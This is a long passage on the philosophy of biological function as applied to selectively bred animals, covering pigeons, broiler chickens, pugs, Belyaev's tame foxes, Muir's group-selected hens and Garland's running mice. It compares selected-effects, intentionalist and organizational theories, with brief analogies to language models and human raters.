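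| Purpose never achieved | A family breeds wary dogs to drive off burglars, but no burglar ever comes | Making the dogs bark at strangers | Driving off burglars |

When the breeder's belief is true, the two functions largely coincide. Artiga regards this as a fault in theories like Sperber's, because they give an umbrella two functions with exactly the same content, keeping off rain. Defenders can answer that the two functions have different sources, and that a hen would keep one if she lost the other. For example, if her keeper died and a new owner kept breeding from the best layers just to win prizes for egg numbers, the trait would still spread because of laying, though the purpose behind the breeding would have changed.

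The dog owner wants good hunting dogs but has no view about chests. If Griffiths is right about the balanced tool, the deep chest has the artifact function of giving stamina, because that effect led people to keep the dogs that had it. But giving stamina is also the chest's biological function, and calling it an artifact function adds only that people did the selecting. If artifact functions require intentions, the chest has no artifact function. Differences that arise by chance have neither kind of function, and these may include some of the differences between Buckley's and Burgess's sheep.

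Longy (2006) holds in *Function and Probability* that a thing can have the function of doing something only if it has some determinate probability of doing it. This condition separates the guard dogs from the pigeons. The family may be right that a wary dog would drive off a burglar, and their dogs probably meet the condition. The pigeon breeders are wrong about what a long tail does. If it has no chance of making a pigeon faster, speed isn't the tail's function in any sense, and the same goes for the racing car's tail and drag.

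Artiga rejects a similar requirement, that there must be some grounds for expecting the object to work. One of his examples is a homeopathic remedy made by diluting duck liver and heart to one part in 10<sup>400</sup> parts of water. He argues that scientists who complain that it doesn't cure anything take for granted that it is for curing. For Artiga, an intention is enough to give an object a function if the person has some control over the object. Someone sitting in a living room can't make the Eiffel Tower a bird's nest just by deciding that it is one. Breeders easily meet this condition, since they choose which birds to breed.

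A breeder may also aim at a trait that never appears, such as square eggs. The breeder then has a purpose, but there is no trait to have a function.

### Whether "fooling people" is a function

Griffiths compares the pigeon's tail to the yellow stripes on a harmless insect, which fool other animals into thinking that the insect is dangerous. The stripes clearly have a function, and the tail seems to meet the conditions for one too, because a breeder who sees it mistakenly believes that the bird is fast and breeds from it. That belief helps to explain why the next generation has more long tails, so the supposed function is more than a new description of the breeder's error.

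But the word "fooling" implies that the belief is false, and its being false did nothing to spread the trait. If flight worked differently and long tails did make pigeons faster, breeders who judged birds by their tails would have made the same choices, and the flock would have come out the same. Breeders chose long-tailed birds because they thought the birds were fast. It is therefore more accurate to say that the tail is for convincing breeders that the bird is fast, whether or not it is. Similarly, a confident answer might convince a rater that it is correct.

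The same is partly true of the insect, since a predator that avoids yellow stripes would avoid them on a stinging insect too. But stripes keep protecting harmless insects only because predators learn to avoid them from striped insects that do sting. If harmless ones became too common, avoiding stripes would no longer benefit predators. Breeders, however, could go on believing that long tails make pigeons fast even if no pigeon were fast because of its tail, as long as they had a bad theory and didn't time the birds.

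The pigeon and the everlasting layer look more alike if we leave out the word "fooling", since both birds' traits spread by winning somebody's approval. But the hen's eggs help cause that approval, whereas the pigeon's speed doesn't, because the tail never made the bird faster.

### One function or two

If convincing breeders is a real function of the tail, perhaps it is the only one, and breeders who say the tail is for speed are wrong about what it is for. Aristotle thought the brain was for cooling the blood, but nobody concludes that cooling is a second function of brains. Griffiths could reply that Aristotle had no part in making brains, whereas the pigeon breeders are responsible for the long tails. The case for a second function depends on this difference.

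Kingma argues against dividing functions in this way. Farmers have bred Holstein cows to give far more milk than their calves need, and she argues that the extra milk has a biological function as well as an engineering function, her term for what is here called an artifact function. Holsteins have outcompeted other cows because their milk attracts people who protect them and help them reproduce, just as nectar attracts bees to flowers and a sweet discharge attracts ants to aphids. Attracting this help is therefore one biological function of the milk. Similarly, the husk of wheat now keeps the seeds together for the harvest instead of scattering them. Human choices shaped these traits, but bees' choices also shaped nectar, and we wouldn't conclude from this that nectar has only an engineering function.

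Kingma mainly discusses organisms that engineers might one day build from scratch. Other philosophers, including Sune Holm and John Basl, deny that the traits of such organisms could get biological functions from human selection, because they don't count human selection as natural selection. Kingma thinks it is natural selection. She concludes that biological and engineering functions lie on a continuum, and that in these organisms any difference between the two disappears.

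This works well for milk, because farmers want milk and cows spread by giving it. It works less well for the long-tailed pigeon, whose tail convinces breeders that the bird is fast but doesn't make it faster. Kingma could still say that the tail has the engineering function of speed. As she notes, theories based on designers' intentions imply that the wings of early aeroplanes were for flying even if the planes couldn't fly. But then the tail has two different functions again.

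Artiga tries to keep artifact function as a single property with two aspects. In a paradigm case, an object belongs to a type that people have reproduced partly because of an effect, and someone with control over the object intends it to have that effect. An object that meets only one of these conditions is a marginal case. A hammer meets both, an amulet against the evil eye meets only the condition about intention, and the totem pole meets only the condition about reproduction.

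Artiga doesn't work out how his theory applies to things that have both biological and artifact functions. If we apply it to the everlasting layer, her trait has one central function, laying more eggs, so we no longer have to count the same effect twice. But the pigeon's tail still has two functions. One is speed, which breeders intend but never get, like the amulet's protection. The other is convincing breeders, which keeps the tail in existence without anyone intending it, like the totem pole's effect on the group.

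One reason to accept the second function is that it gives us a standard by which the tail can fail. Suppose a pigeon has a magnificent tail that attracts the most mates in the loft, but the bird loses every race. The tail succeeds at its biological function. The owner may still feel that it has failed, and on the two-function view he is right. But he can be disappointed even if the tail doesn't have the function of speed, just as people can be disappointed by rain at a picnic without thinking that the weather has the function of keeping them dry.

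Explaining why so many pigeons have long tails doesn't require a second function either. Breeders wanted fast pigeons, thought long tails would help, and bred from the birds that had them. Speed is part of this explanation only as something the breeders wanted and thought long tails would help produce.

The racing car raises a further problem for how Griffiths separates the two functions. Suppose later designers copied the tapered tail from earlier cars because its shape convinced them that it reduced drag. Griffiths measures an artifact's fitness by its tendency to be reproduced, not by how well it works. On that measure, convincing people seems to be as much a function of the car's tail as of the pigeon's. If both tails have that function, "biological" is the wrong name for it, because cars are not organisms.

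The two-function view is right that the effect that got a trait or design copied can differ from the effect people wanted, and that we lose information if we report only one. But the effect breeders wanted is a function of an animal's trait, and not just a fact about the breeders, only if a person's purpose can become the trait's purpose.

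## The view that the purpose belongs to the breeder and not to the animal or plant

People like a pug's flat face, but it makes breathing harder. The skull is short and the soft tissue inside has not shrunk to match, so it crowds the airway, and many pugs snore, tire quickly and overheat on warm days. Broiler chickens, which are bred for meat, reach slaughter weight in about six weeks, and some grow too heavy for their legs or hearts. In such cases the trait seems to serve no purpose of the animal's, only that of the breeder, who wanted a certain look or cheap meat.

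Several theories of function seem to support this view, though some of them support it less than they first appear to.

### The maker's intention

Intentionalism is the view that an artifact's function is the purpose its maker intended it to serve. Eaton, who rejects it, calls it the dominant view among philosophers who discuss artifact functions. She quotes Valerie Hardcastle, who thinks we only have to ask the engineers to find out what a microwave oven is for. If we extend this to breeding, a pug's face is for whatever its breeders intended. Someone could also apply the view to a language model, whose functions would then come from the intentions of the people who rate its outputs.

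Harm to the animal doesn't count against intentionalism, because the theory doesn't require a thing to benefit from its own function. A candle is for giving light even though it uses itself up. Intentionalists can also sensibly treat the pug's wheezing as a side effect that nobody wanted. Eaton grants that the theory has another strength, since the maker's idea of the purpose supplies a standard. A pug puppy with a long muzzle, for example, falls short of what the breeder was trying to produce.

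The theory requires a maker, such as the design team behind a microwave oven, but breeds often lack one. Many took shape over centuries, through people who never met and who wanted different things. Darwin's keeper of pointers changed the breed without planning to, and on this theory those changes have no function.

Eaton's main objection is that an intention has no way of passing into an object. An intentionalist can answer that a thing might have a function in the way that a sheep has an owner. But ownership can change overnight without any change in the sheep. If functions work in the same way, a pug's face could acquire a new function each time the dog changed hands, and we would lose the difference between what a thing is for and how somebody happens to use it.

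An intentionalist can restore the difference by counting only the maker's original intention, but then functions can never change, and some do. Eaton's example is the cigarette lighter socket in cars, which now mainly powers portable devices. She compares the maker's intention to what a speaker means by a sentence, which can differ from what the sentence means. She still accepts that makers are often reliable guides to function, because they usually do the selecting and know which effect led them to make more of the thing. Breeders' reports are useful evidence for the same reason, except where breeders are wrong about the effect, as Griffiths's pigeon breeders are.

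Eaton's objection doesn't show that bred traits have functions. Someone could agree that no intention can pass into a pug's face and conclude that people admire the face but it has no function. Eaton's own view also requires that a history of selection can give the face a function.

### Ayala's internal and external purposes

In *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology*, the biologist Francisco Ayala (1970) distinguishes two kinds of teleology, or directedness towards an end. Organisms and their features, such as wings for flying, have internal teleology, which natural selection explains. Tools and machines, such as knives for cutting, have external teleology, which comes from the conscious purposes of their makers. The distinction seems to help those who deny that a pug's face has a purpose of its own, since the breeder's purpose comes from outside the dog.

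But Ayala also gives a test for internal teleology, and bred traits pass it. A feature has an internal purpose if it helps the organism that has it to survive or reproduce, and if this usefulness explains why the feature is there. Usefulness to other species doesn't count, so although birds and people eat wild corn, feeding them is not a function of its seeds. A peacock's display is for attracting a mate, and it is an accident that people find it beautiful, because their pleasure doesn't help the peacock reproduce. Here Ayala adds an exception in brackets: "except, of course, in the case of artificial selection by man".

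The exception follows from Ayala's test. If people bred peacocks for their looks, pleasing people would help the birds reproduce, and this would explain why later birds had such fine plumage. The pug's face passes the test for the same reason. Its effect on breathing doesn't change the result, because Ayala measures usefulness by reproduction, not by comfort or health.

But Ayala also sorts purposes by what produced them, and by that standard a breeder's deliberate work looks external. In the 1970 paper, a bred trait could perhaps have both kinds of purpose, since Ayala writes only that organisms do not "in general" have external teleology. His undated restatement, Counterbalance's *Teleology and Teleological Explanations*, leaves less room for this because it defines natural, or internal, teleology as the kind that is not due to an agent's purposeful action. A trait that a breeder produced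 deliberately would then have only an external purpose, while one that Darwin's keeper of pointers produced unintentionally would have an internal one.

This classification is based on a trait's origin, not on whether the trait helps its bearers reproduce. Deliberately bred traits usually do help, because the breeder makes sure of it. If "external" means only that somebody planned the trait, an external trait can still pass Ayala's test of usefulness.

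### What the organism needs

Organizational theories base a trait's function on what it does in the living animal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) explains that, on these theories, a trait has a function when its activity helps to maintain the organism's complex organization, which keeps the trait itself in existence. For example, the heart pumps blood that carries oxygen and nutrients around the body, and the heart's own cells need both. The definition does not refer to the history of selection.

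This looks like the best theory for someone who thinks that a harmful trait can't have a function, since a pug's flat face obstructs the air supply that every tissue in the dog needs, including those of the face. But the face also seems to help maintain the dog. It charms the owner, who feeds the dog and takes it to the vet, and this care keeps both the dog and its face alive.

A defender of the theory who required the whole loop to lie inside the body would exclude too much, because loops in the wild also run through other animals. A cuckoo chick gets its food by opening its mouth wide in front of the bird whose nest it occupies, and it would be strange to deny that this is what the gaping is for. If the cuckoo's gape has a function, it is hard to see why the pug's face can't have the function of attracting care, even though it also harms the dog.

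A broiler's fast growth, by contrast, doesn't win the individual bird better care, and it means the farmer kills the bird sooner. Growth beyond what its legs can carry does nothing to maintain the bird, so an organizational theory that considers only the individual's lifetime implies that this extra growth has no function. The broiler is therefore a better example than the pug for the view that the purpose belongs to the breeder.

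In *Rethinking Biological Functions*, Hanzhe Dong and Gualtiero Piccinini defend a related theory, the goal-contribution account. They argue that functions are the regular contributions that a type of trait makes to an organism's biological goals, which are survival, development, reproduction and helping others. On this account, a new mutation that lets a bacterium digest a new sugar has a function immediately, before selection has acted on it. A lucky accident isn't a regular contribution, so if a headache sends somebody to the pharmacy just before a bomb destroys the office, headaches don't acquire the function of saving people from bombs.

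Dong and Piccinini don't discuss breeding, but their list of goals includes reproduction. Breeders regularly mate flat-faced dogs because of their faces, so the face regularly contributes to reproduction and seems to have a function on this account too. It also works against survival, another goal on the list. The account allows for trade-offs between functions. In the standard example, digestion slows during exercise because the muscles need the blood, but that trade-off is temporary, while a pug's breathing problems are lasting.

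Even the broiler's growth could have a function by "helping", because Dong and Piccinini include help to members of other species, and a bird that quickly turns feed into meat benefits people. But Dong and Piccinini also describe organisms as spending energy in pursuit of their goals, and it is a stretch to say that a chicken pursues being eaten. One could instead treat the broiler as an artifact. In a follow-up, *Rethinking Functions*, they hold that an artifact's functions are its regular contributions to its users' goals, however the artifact came about. The extra growth would then be for the farmer, which comes close to saying that the purpose belongs to people and not to the bird. But the purpose would belong to whoever uses the bird now, and the breeder's intention would not matter.

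If most pugs breathe badly, does the pug's airway, as distinct from its face, stop being for breathing? Hundertmark, Roloff and Bellazzi argue in *Selection is Inescapable (Part 2)* that the goal-contribution account runs into trouble because it ignores selection. In one of their cases, which is very similar to the pug's, pneumonia spreads so widely that most lungs no longer supply enough oxygen. If functions are regular contributions, lungs seem to lose their function just when we most want to say that they are failing.

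Dong and Piccinini reply that a trait's function is whatever it does when it contributes to a goal. Very few sperm fertilise an egg, but when a sperm contributes to reproduction, it almost always does so by fertilising one. By the same reasoning, a pug's airway is for moving air even if most pugs' airways move too little. In a comment on their reply, Fabian Hundertmark objects that if no trait of the type has to perform the function, a womb could have the function of releasing eggs simply because releasing them would be useful. If some must perform it, he argues, a new and better version of a trait could make most of the existing ones count as defective.

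Selected-effects theorists don't have this problem. The pug's distant ancestors survived because their airways let them breathe, and puppies that can't breathe at all still die, whatever the breeder wants. Selection for flat faces has made the airway worse at its function without giving it a different one.

### Capacities without purposes

Robert Cummins's causal-role account makes the history of selection irrelevant in another way, because it defines a part's function as what the part contributes to some capacity of a larger system. The broiler's growth has the function of adding weight quickly when we are explaining how a farm produces meat, and of overloading the bird's legs when we are explaining how it becomes lame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the method extends to disease and death. Some commentators count this in its favour, while others think it departs too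 far from how biologists normally talk.

The account also doesn't allow for malfunction, and Cummins denies that it needs to. On this account, a heart that has a hole in the wall between its chambers and can't circulate enough blood to sustain life lacks the function of doing so. A pug's airway that can't supply enough air would likewise lack the function of supplying it. But a vet who calls the airway defective means more than that it lacks a function, and so does a breeder who calls a long-muzzled pug a failure.

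Cummins's account describes what parts do within a system that someone has chosen to study, and that system may or may not include the breeder. Because the account doesn't assign purposes at all, it supports intentionalism no more than it supports the selected-effects theory.

### Organisms that people design

Environmental ethicists have argued about organisms that engineers build from scratch, a more extreme case than breeding. The argument began with Gary Varner's attempt to show that trees and bacteria have interests of their own, although they feel nothing, and that tools have no interests. On Varner's theory, something is in such an organism's interest if it helps a part of the organism do what natural selection favoured that part for doing. Tools have no such interests because natural selection did not produce them.

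Sune Holm objects with an imaginary organism called Arto, which engineers create only to sustain itself and reproduce. Arto's membrane filters what enters and leaves. If the membrane stops filtering, that seems bad for Arto, just as it would be bad for a yeast cell. But Arto has no naturally selected ancestors, so Varner has to say it has no interests. Holm proposes to base interests on an organism's capacity to maintain itself, however the organism originated.

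Basl, in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, replies that selection can confer functions without being natural. On his view, Arto's membrane is for filtering because its designers chose it for that. He concedes that nobody has a well-developed account of how intentions and actions combine to produce functions in artifacts, and that design can happen without the variation, inheritance and differences in fitness that natural selection usually involves. Breeding has all three, so someone who finds Basl's claim about Arto's membrane too generous can still accept that the pug's face has a function.

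Both views have awkward consequences. Basl accepts that ordinary artifacts have interests too, so things can be good or bad for a clock, though he adds that we may have reason to care only about the interests of organisms. He points out that Holm may have to grant interests to candle flames and hurricanes, since they also maintain themselves. But neither of them thinks that being designed for a purpose prevents an organism from having a good of its own. This seems right, since the origin of a goal doesn't settle whose goal it is. A daughter's love of sailing is her own even if her parents took her sailing in the hope that she would love it.

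Harmful traits are a problem for a different part of Varner's theory, the step from what a part is for to what is good for the organism. Researchers have engineered mice to develop cancer. If they chose a gene because it causes tumours, then causing tumours is what the gene is for, at least on a theory that allows human selection to confer functions. Anything that helps the gene cause tumours would then be in the mouse's interest, which is absurd. Holm counts avoiding this result as an advantage of his own theory. The broiler raises the same problem, because rich feed helps the bird grow as breeders intended but makes it lame.

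Basl could point out that mice and chickens feel pain and so also have psychological interests, which Varner's theory of unfeeling organisms was never meant to cover. But this only weighs a chicken's interest in avoiding pain against its supposed interest in growing too fast for its legs. It would be better to deny that the chicken has the second interest at all, even if the growth has a function.

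### Functions that harm their bearers

Some critics think a theory of function should not allow this separation. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, argue that a successful theory must account for benefit to the organism, and they object that selected-effects theories treat benefit as irrelevant. In their view, natural selection is a passive filter on traits. It does not keep organisms alive, and organisms must already be keeping themselves alive before it has anything to filter. They therefore want to define function by the work through which an organism holds off its own decay.

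A selected-effects theorist can agree that selection does not pump blood or digest food. The theory explains why organisms have the parts that do these things, and the explanation doesn't always involve a benefit to the individual. A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, because her barbed sting stays in the skin and tears away part of her abdomen, but the sting's function is still to defend the colony. If a function had to benefit its bearer, the sting would not have this function, even though no breeder was involved. If a benefit to the colony or the bee's genes is enough, then the pug's face qualifies as well, because it has greatly increased the number of pugs.

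On this theory, the pug's flat face has a function because it explains why breeders chose the parents of today's pugs. The case for fast growth in broilers is less direct, because the birds people eat die before they can breed. Their parents carry the same genes, but farmers restrict the parents' feed because birds that eat freely become too heavy to breed well. The parents therefore grow more slowly, but farmers breed them because their offspring grow fast. If we accept breeding as a form of natural selection, Neander's definition can cover this case, because it counts a trait's contribution to the reproduction of relatives. By the same definition, the jaws of soldier ants, which never breed, have the function of fighting.

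We can therefore accept much of what makes the breeder's-purpose view attractive and still say that bred traits have functions. The farmer wants cheap meat, people eat the meat, and the bird may be worse off for the extra weight. Fast growth can still have a function, because on the selected-effects theory its function depends only on which of its effects led people to keep breeding birds that have it.

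## What breeding experiments show about which effects were selected

Broiler chickens grow fast, and many are also placid. Farmers may have bred from the fast growers and got placid birds as well, or they may have preferred birds that were easy to handle. To assign functions to these traits, a selected-effects theorist needs to know which effect led farmers to choose the birds they did, and on most farms nobody wrote that down. Breeding experiments give better evidence because the experimenters record what they measured and which animals they kept, and they often maintain a comparison line with parents chosen at random.

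### The breeder's equation

Breeders predict the result of their choices with a short formula:

R = h² × S

S is the selection differential, the average of the chosen parents minus the average of the original population. R is the response, the average of the offspring minus the average of the original population. The heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variation that comes from genetic differences parents reliably pass on.

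Suppose the hens in a flock lay 200 eggs a year on average. The keeper breeds from hens that average 240 and mates them with cocks from equally good families, so S is 40 eggs. If the heritability is 0.25, R is 10, and the daughters should average 210. The rest of the parents' advantage came from things like good food and luck, which chicks don't inherit. If the keeper picks the cocks at random, S falls to 20 and the daughters should average 205.

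The equation does not show why the keeper chose those hens. If they happen to have paler legs than average, the selection differential for leg colour will not be zero, even if the keeper never looked at their legs. In Sober's terms, S measures selection *of* a trait, not selection *for* it. Biologists get closer to measuring selection for a trait with the selection gradient, which estimates how much the trait improves an animal's chances of breeding when the other measured traits stay the same. If the keeper does not favour pale-legged hens over dark-legged hens that lay equally well, the gradient for leg colour is zero. But the method covers only measured traits, and an unmeasured cause can make a by-product look like the trait that mattered.

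When a keeper selects for eggs, other traits that share genes with laying change too. Breeders call this a correlated response. They can predict it by multiplying the increase in eggs by the average change in the second trait's genetic value per extra egg of genetic value. If hens with genes for one more egg a year also tend to have genes for 0.2 more pecks an hour at their neighbours, selection that adds 10 eggs a year also adds 2 pecks an hour. Traits linked to laying only through food don't change this way. Well-fed hens may lay more and have glossier feathers, but breeding from them won't make the next generation's feathers glossier.

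A trait that changes in this way may itself be selected for. Suppose a gene makes hens calm, and calm hens lay more because they waste less energy. Calmness then helps cause the laying that gets hens chosen, so there is selection for calmness too. If the gene instead raises laying through one hormone and calms the hen through another, calmness is a by-product. The keeper's records could look the same in both cases. An experimenter could distinguish the two cases by calming some hens without changing their genes, perhaps by keeping them somewhere quieter, and seeing whether they lay more.

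Experimenters can also select for each trait in a separate line. *Genetic response and metabolic adaptation to partial-record selection for egg production* describes a four-generation experiment on 2,880 Egyptian hens, with one line selected for number of eggs, one for egg weight, and one left unselected as a control.

### Foxes bred for tameness

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness, starting with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. A tester put a hand into each fox's cage, and Belyaev bred from the foxes that reacted with the least fear. Researchers also bred a line for aggression and kept other foxes without selecting them for behaviour. Centrum.cz's *Nejdelší domestikační experiment na světě běží od roku 1959* (2026) reports that the experiment had passed 50 generations by 2020, and that researchers limit the foxes' contact with people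 so that they can attribute friendliness to breeding rather than handling.

In the familiar account, ten generations of selection turned wild foxes into animals that craved attention, and floppy ears, curled tails and white patches appeared along with the tameness. Many domestic mammals supposedly share these traits, which biologists call the domestication syndrome. If this account is right, the experimenters selected for tameness, and the other traits are by-products. *The domestication of the larynx* (a 2024 review) still interprets the experiment this way, and cites a similar experiment on wild-caught rats.

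Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, dispute much of this story. Belyaev started with farmed foxes rather than wild ones. Fur farmers on Prince Edward Island in Canada had bred their ancestors since the 1880s, and some of those ancestors were already friendly, spotted or floppy-eared. The farmers had deliberately bred for white markings. Lord and colleagues propose that a trait belongs to the syndrome only if it appeared or rose sharply when selection for tameness began, is significantly more common in the selected population, and is more common in the tamer individuals within that population. They found no trait in the foxes that met all three conditions. The table gives their frequencies for four of the traits.

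| Trait | Foxes selected for tameness | Unselected foxes | Present earlier on Prince Edward Island? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% | Yes |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% | Unknown |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% | Yes |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% | Yes |

The ears, the most famous part of the story, have the weakest support, since only about two foxes in a thousand had slow-rising ears in each population. White patches are harder to dismiss. Selection always works on existing variation, so the spotted foxes in Canada don't show that spots failed to spread as a by-product in Siberia. Lyudmila Trut, who has worked on the experiment from the start, also rejects the argument from the foxes' origins. Science News' *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story* reports her estimate that more than 90 per cent of the fur-farm foxes were very fearful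 or aggressive.

Chance could also explain the spots. The population went through three bottlenecks: in Canada, on import to Russia and at the start of the experiment. Lord and colleagues argue that even large genetic differences between small populations can arise by chance. A later genetic survey somewhat weakens this argument. According to the University of Illinois's Institute for Genomic Biology, the Siberian populations are among the most genetically diverse captive foxes, probably because the breeders planned matings carefully.

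The third condition may also be too strict, a general complaint in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a published reply. If a gene for tameness also causes spots in some foxes, and every fox in the tame line now has it, the spotted foxes in that line needn't be any tamer than the rest. A better test is to cross the tame line with the aggressive one and then breed the offspring with each other, which reshuffles the genes. If the calmer grandchildren are still more often spotted, either one gene affects both traits or the genes for each lie close together on a chromosome. Lord and colleagues report that in rats selected for tameness, white spots were not associated with reduced fear. Guerrero‐Bosagna, Pértille and colleagues (2025), in *Selection for Tameness in Red Junglefowl Recapitulates Genetic Loci*, used such a cross to study tameness and brain composition in the wild ancestor of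 the chicken, after eight generations of selection for high or low fear of people.

Lord and colleagues also suggest that testers may have unconsciously given spotted foxes better scores. The testers could see the foxes' coats and tails, and Belyaev had designed the experiment to find out whether such traits accompany tameness. If so, the spots helped foxes get chosen, which means they were selected for and have the function of winning testers' approval. Having people score films in which the coat is hidden would remove this influence.

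Other traits may simply result from tameness. Some of the selected foxes have a longer breeding season, and Lord and colleagues suggest that this is because frightened animals breed poorly in captivity. In an early study from the farm, foxes that grew more fearful with age stopped breeding early in the year. No pups survived from matings outside the normal season, so those matings left no descendants and cannot be said to have a function. Play in chickens may also result from tameness. In *Selection for tameness alters play-like behaviour in red junglefowl*, Oscarsson, Gjøen and Jensen (2025) selected birds for high or low fear of people for 14 generations. The low-fear chicks played more, although nobody had selected their ancestors for play.

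El Cronista's *Científicos descubren qué cambia en el cerebro de los zorros* describes a study published in November 2026 that compared the brains of three tame foxes, three aggressive ones and three wild ones. The tame foxes had fewer neurons with a certain oestrogen receptor in the ventromedial hypothalamus, a region involved in defence and aggression. In mice, switching on neurons of this type can trigger an immediate attack. If having fewer of them makes foxes calmer, the reduction helped get tame foxes chosen for breeding, and a selected-effects theorist should say that its function is to keep the fox calm around people. Nine brains are too few, however, to rule out a chance difference between the lines.

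Neuroscience News' *Breeding Foxes for Opposite Behaviors Produces Similar Brain Changes* describes an MRI study that found larger brains in both the tame and the aggressive foxes than in conventional farm foxes. Since the two lines were bred for opposite behaviors, larger brains can hardly have the function of making foxes tame. They may help with something both breeding programmes required, or they may be an accident of how the lines began.

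### The best hens and the best cages

Laying hens in shared cages sometimes peck one another to death. In 1982 the geneticist William Muir began an experiment with White Leghorns to breed birds that could live together. He housed the daughters of each cock together in one cage and kept or rejected the whole family (Muir 1996, *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*). Yearly deaths in these cages fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 8.8 per cent in the sixth, close to the 9.1 per cent in an unselected control line kept one bird to a cage. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237, largely because hens lived longer, though the survivors also laid more often.

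Because the control birds lived alone, they can't show how much of the fall in deaths came from better care over the years. Craig and Muir (1996) made a fairer comparison after seven generations. They put selected, control and commercial hens in the same kind of 12-bird cage with their beaks intact. The selected hens fought less than the controls, and the commercial hens fought most. But in contests between two birds, selected hens were no gentler than control hens, and selected cocks were more aggressive than control cocks. Selection had therefore reduced fighting in group cages without making the birds more peaceful in general. Muir had selected for whatever kept a cage of sisters alive and laying, so the hens' restraint in the cage has the function of keeping the group alive and laying. The cocks' aggression is at most a by-product of that selection, and it may be due to chance, since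 there was only one selected line.

*Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013) reports that earlier work by Muir and Craig compared group selection with selection of the best individual layers, using the same base stock. Individual selection lowered yearly egg production and increased deaths from pecking and cannibalism, the opposite of what group selection did.

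Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, explain how choosing the best can make a flock worse. A hen's genes affect her own laying and also that of her cage-mates. Her total breeding value, which is what her genes contribute to the population's average, is

A<sub>D</sub> + (n − 1)A<sub>S</sub>

where A<sub>D</sub> is the effect on her own laying, A<sub>S</sub> is the effect on each cage-mate, and n is the number of birds in the cage. Suppose a bully's genes add six eggs to her own total and take one egg from each of eleven cage-mates. Her total breeding value is 6 − 11 = −5. A breeder who ranks hens one by one will favour her, and if such hens are common among the best layers, the next generation will lay fewer eggs. A breeder who ranks cages will reject hers.

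Muir and colleagues calculated a "realized heritability" for the group-selected hens by dividing the response by the selection differential, and at first it came out above 1, which is impossible for an ordinary heritability. The effect on cage-mates also explains this result, because a hen's offspring inherited her effects on other birds as well as on herself, and those effects add up across a cage.

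In a line of individually selected layers, aggression has the function of securing food if aggressive hens lay more because they keep other hens from the feed. It has this function even though no breeder wanted it, because it helped to get those hens chosen. If the genes for heavy laying merely make hens aggressive as well, the aggression is a by-product. *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production* notes that selection for more eggs also makes hens mature earlier and become more dominant, which would fit the second explanation. An experimenter could test this by housing hens from the same families alone and in groups. If the aggressive families lay more only when they have cage-mates to push aside, aggression is helping them lay.

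Muir's quail experiment shows that what gets selected can change even when the breeder's goal stays the same. The researchers selected two lines of quail for weight at 43 days and ranked the birds in both by the same statistical method. They housed one line in cages of 16 relatives and the other in cages of 16 birds from different families. Over 17 rounds of selection, weight rose by 1.30 grams a round in the family cages and 0.13 grams in the mixed cages, and fewer birds died in the family cages (6.6 per cent against 8.5 per cent). In a family cage, an aggressive bird injured its own relatives and so lowered its family's ranking. Restraint therefore helped a bird's family get chosen.

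Breeders still face this problem. *Comparison of linear mixed models for genetic feather score analysis* reports that feather pecking has increased since the European Union's ban on conventional battery cages took effect in 2012. Watching for pecks takes too much labour, so many researchers score the damage to each hen's feathers instead. This score mostly reflects how badly other hens have pecked her, so a breeder who kept the hens with the best plumage might select for avoiding attack rather than for leaving other hens alone.

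### Mice bred for running

In 1993 the biologist Theodore Garland and his colleagues began breeding mice to run long distances on wheels. They divided the descendants of 224 laboratory mice into eight lines. In four lines, they gave each young mouse a wheel for six days, counted the wheel's turns on the last two days, and bred from the top runners in each family. In the other four, the control lines, they chose parents without regard to running. The selected lines came to run 2.5 to 3 times as far as the controls, mostly by running faster rather than longer, and stopped improving after roughly 16 to 28 generations.

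Researchers selected mice for running on a wheel, which could have increased their drive to run, their ability to keep going, or both. In one experiment on mice that had reached the plateau, a drug that raised the amount of oxygen they could use during hard exercise did not make them run further. This suggests that motivation, not ability, was by then the limit, though earlier generations may have needed both to run further.

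Because Garland's team had four selected lines, they could look for changes that happened repeatedly, which is impossible with a single line of tame foxes. Higher running evolved in all four, so chance is not a plausible explanation. A mutation that halves the muscle in the hind legs became common in only two of the selected lines, and eventually spread to every mouse in one of them. It also appeared in a control line but later disappeared. Statistical modelling suggested that selection had favoured the mutation in the running lines. Small muscles may help mice run, in which case that is their function, but if the mutation helps running in some other way, they are a by-product.

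A recent mouse experiment on tameness has the same advantage. *Increased abundance of Limosilactobacillus reuteri in the gut* reports on two selected and two control lines after 27 generations. Mice in both selected lines spent longer touching a human hand, the behaviour the researchers had selected for.

### Selection without picking, and traits that spread by luck

Experimenters can also change a population without choosing any individuals. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski put the same strain of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* into twelve flasks with a little glucose. Every day, someone moves a hundredth of each culture to a fresh flask, without selecting which bacteria to move. The bacteria that multiply fastest on the glucose leave more descendants in the next flask. The populations have now passed 75,000 generations.

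All twelve populations lost the ability to feed on ribose, a sugar that the flasks don't contain, within 2,000 generations. The loss was an advantage, not just decay through disuse. When the researchers grew new mutants that couldn't use ribose in competition with their parent strain, the mutants were 1 to 2 per cent fitter. The mutation also happened unusually often, which sped up its spread. The loss is a little like the hen's missing urge to sit, because an absence was an advantage, but here nobody cared whether the populations could use ribose. The selection was therefore natural even by a strict reading of Neander's definition, although people built the environment. A selected-effects theorist can say that the loss was favoured, but can't state its function until somebody finds out how it speeds growth.

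People have created such environments by accident, too. The National Academy of Sciences' *In the Light of Evolution* (2009) describes how wildcats probably began living near early farming settlements and eating the rodents and refuse there. The cats that tolerated people did well, long before anyone bred cats for company. Hunters can even select against the size they want if they kill the largest deer and leave the smaller ones to breed. Small size then has the function of not attracting hunters.

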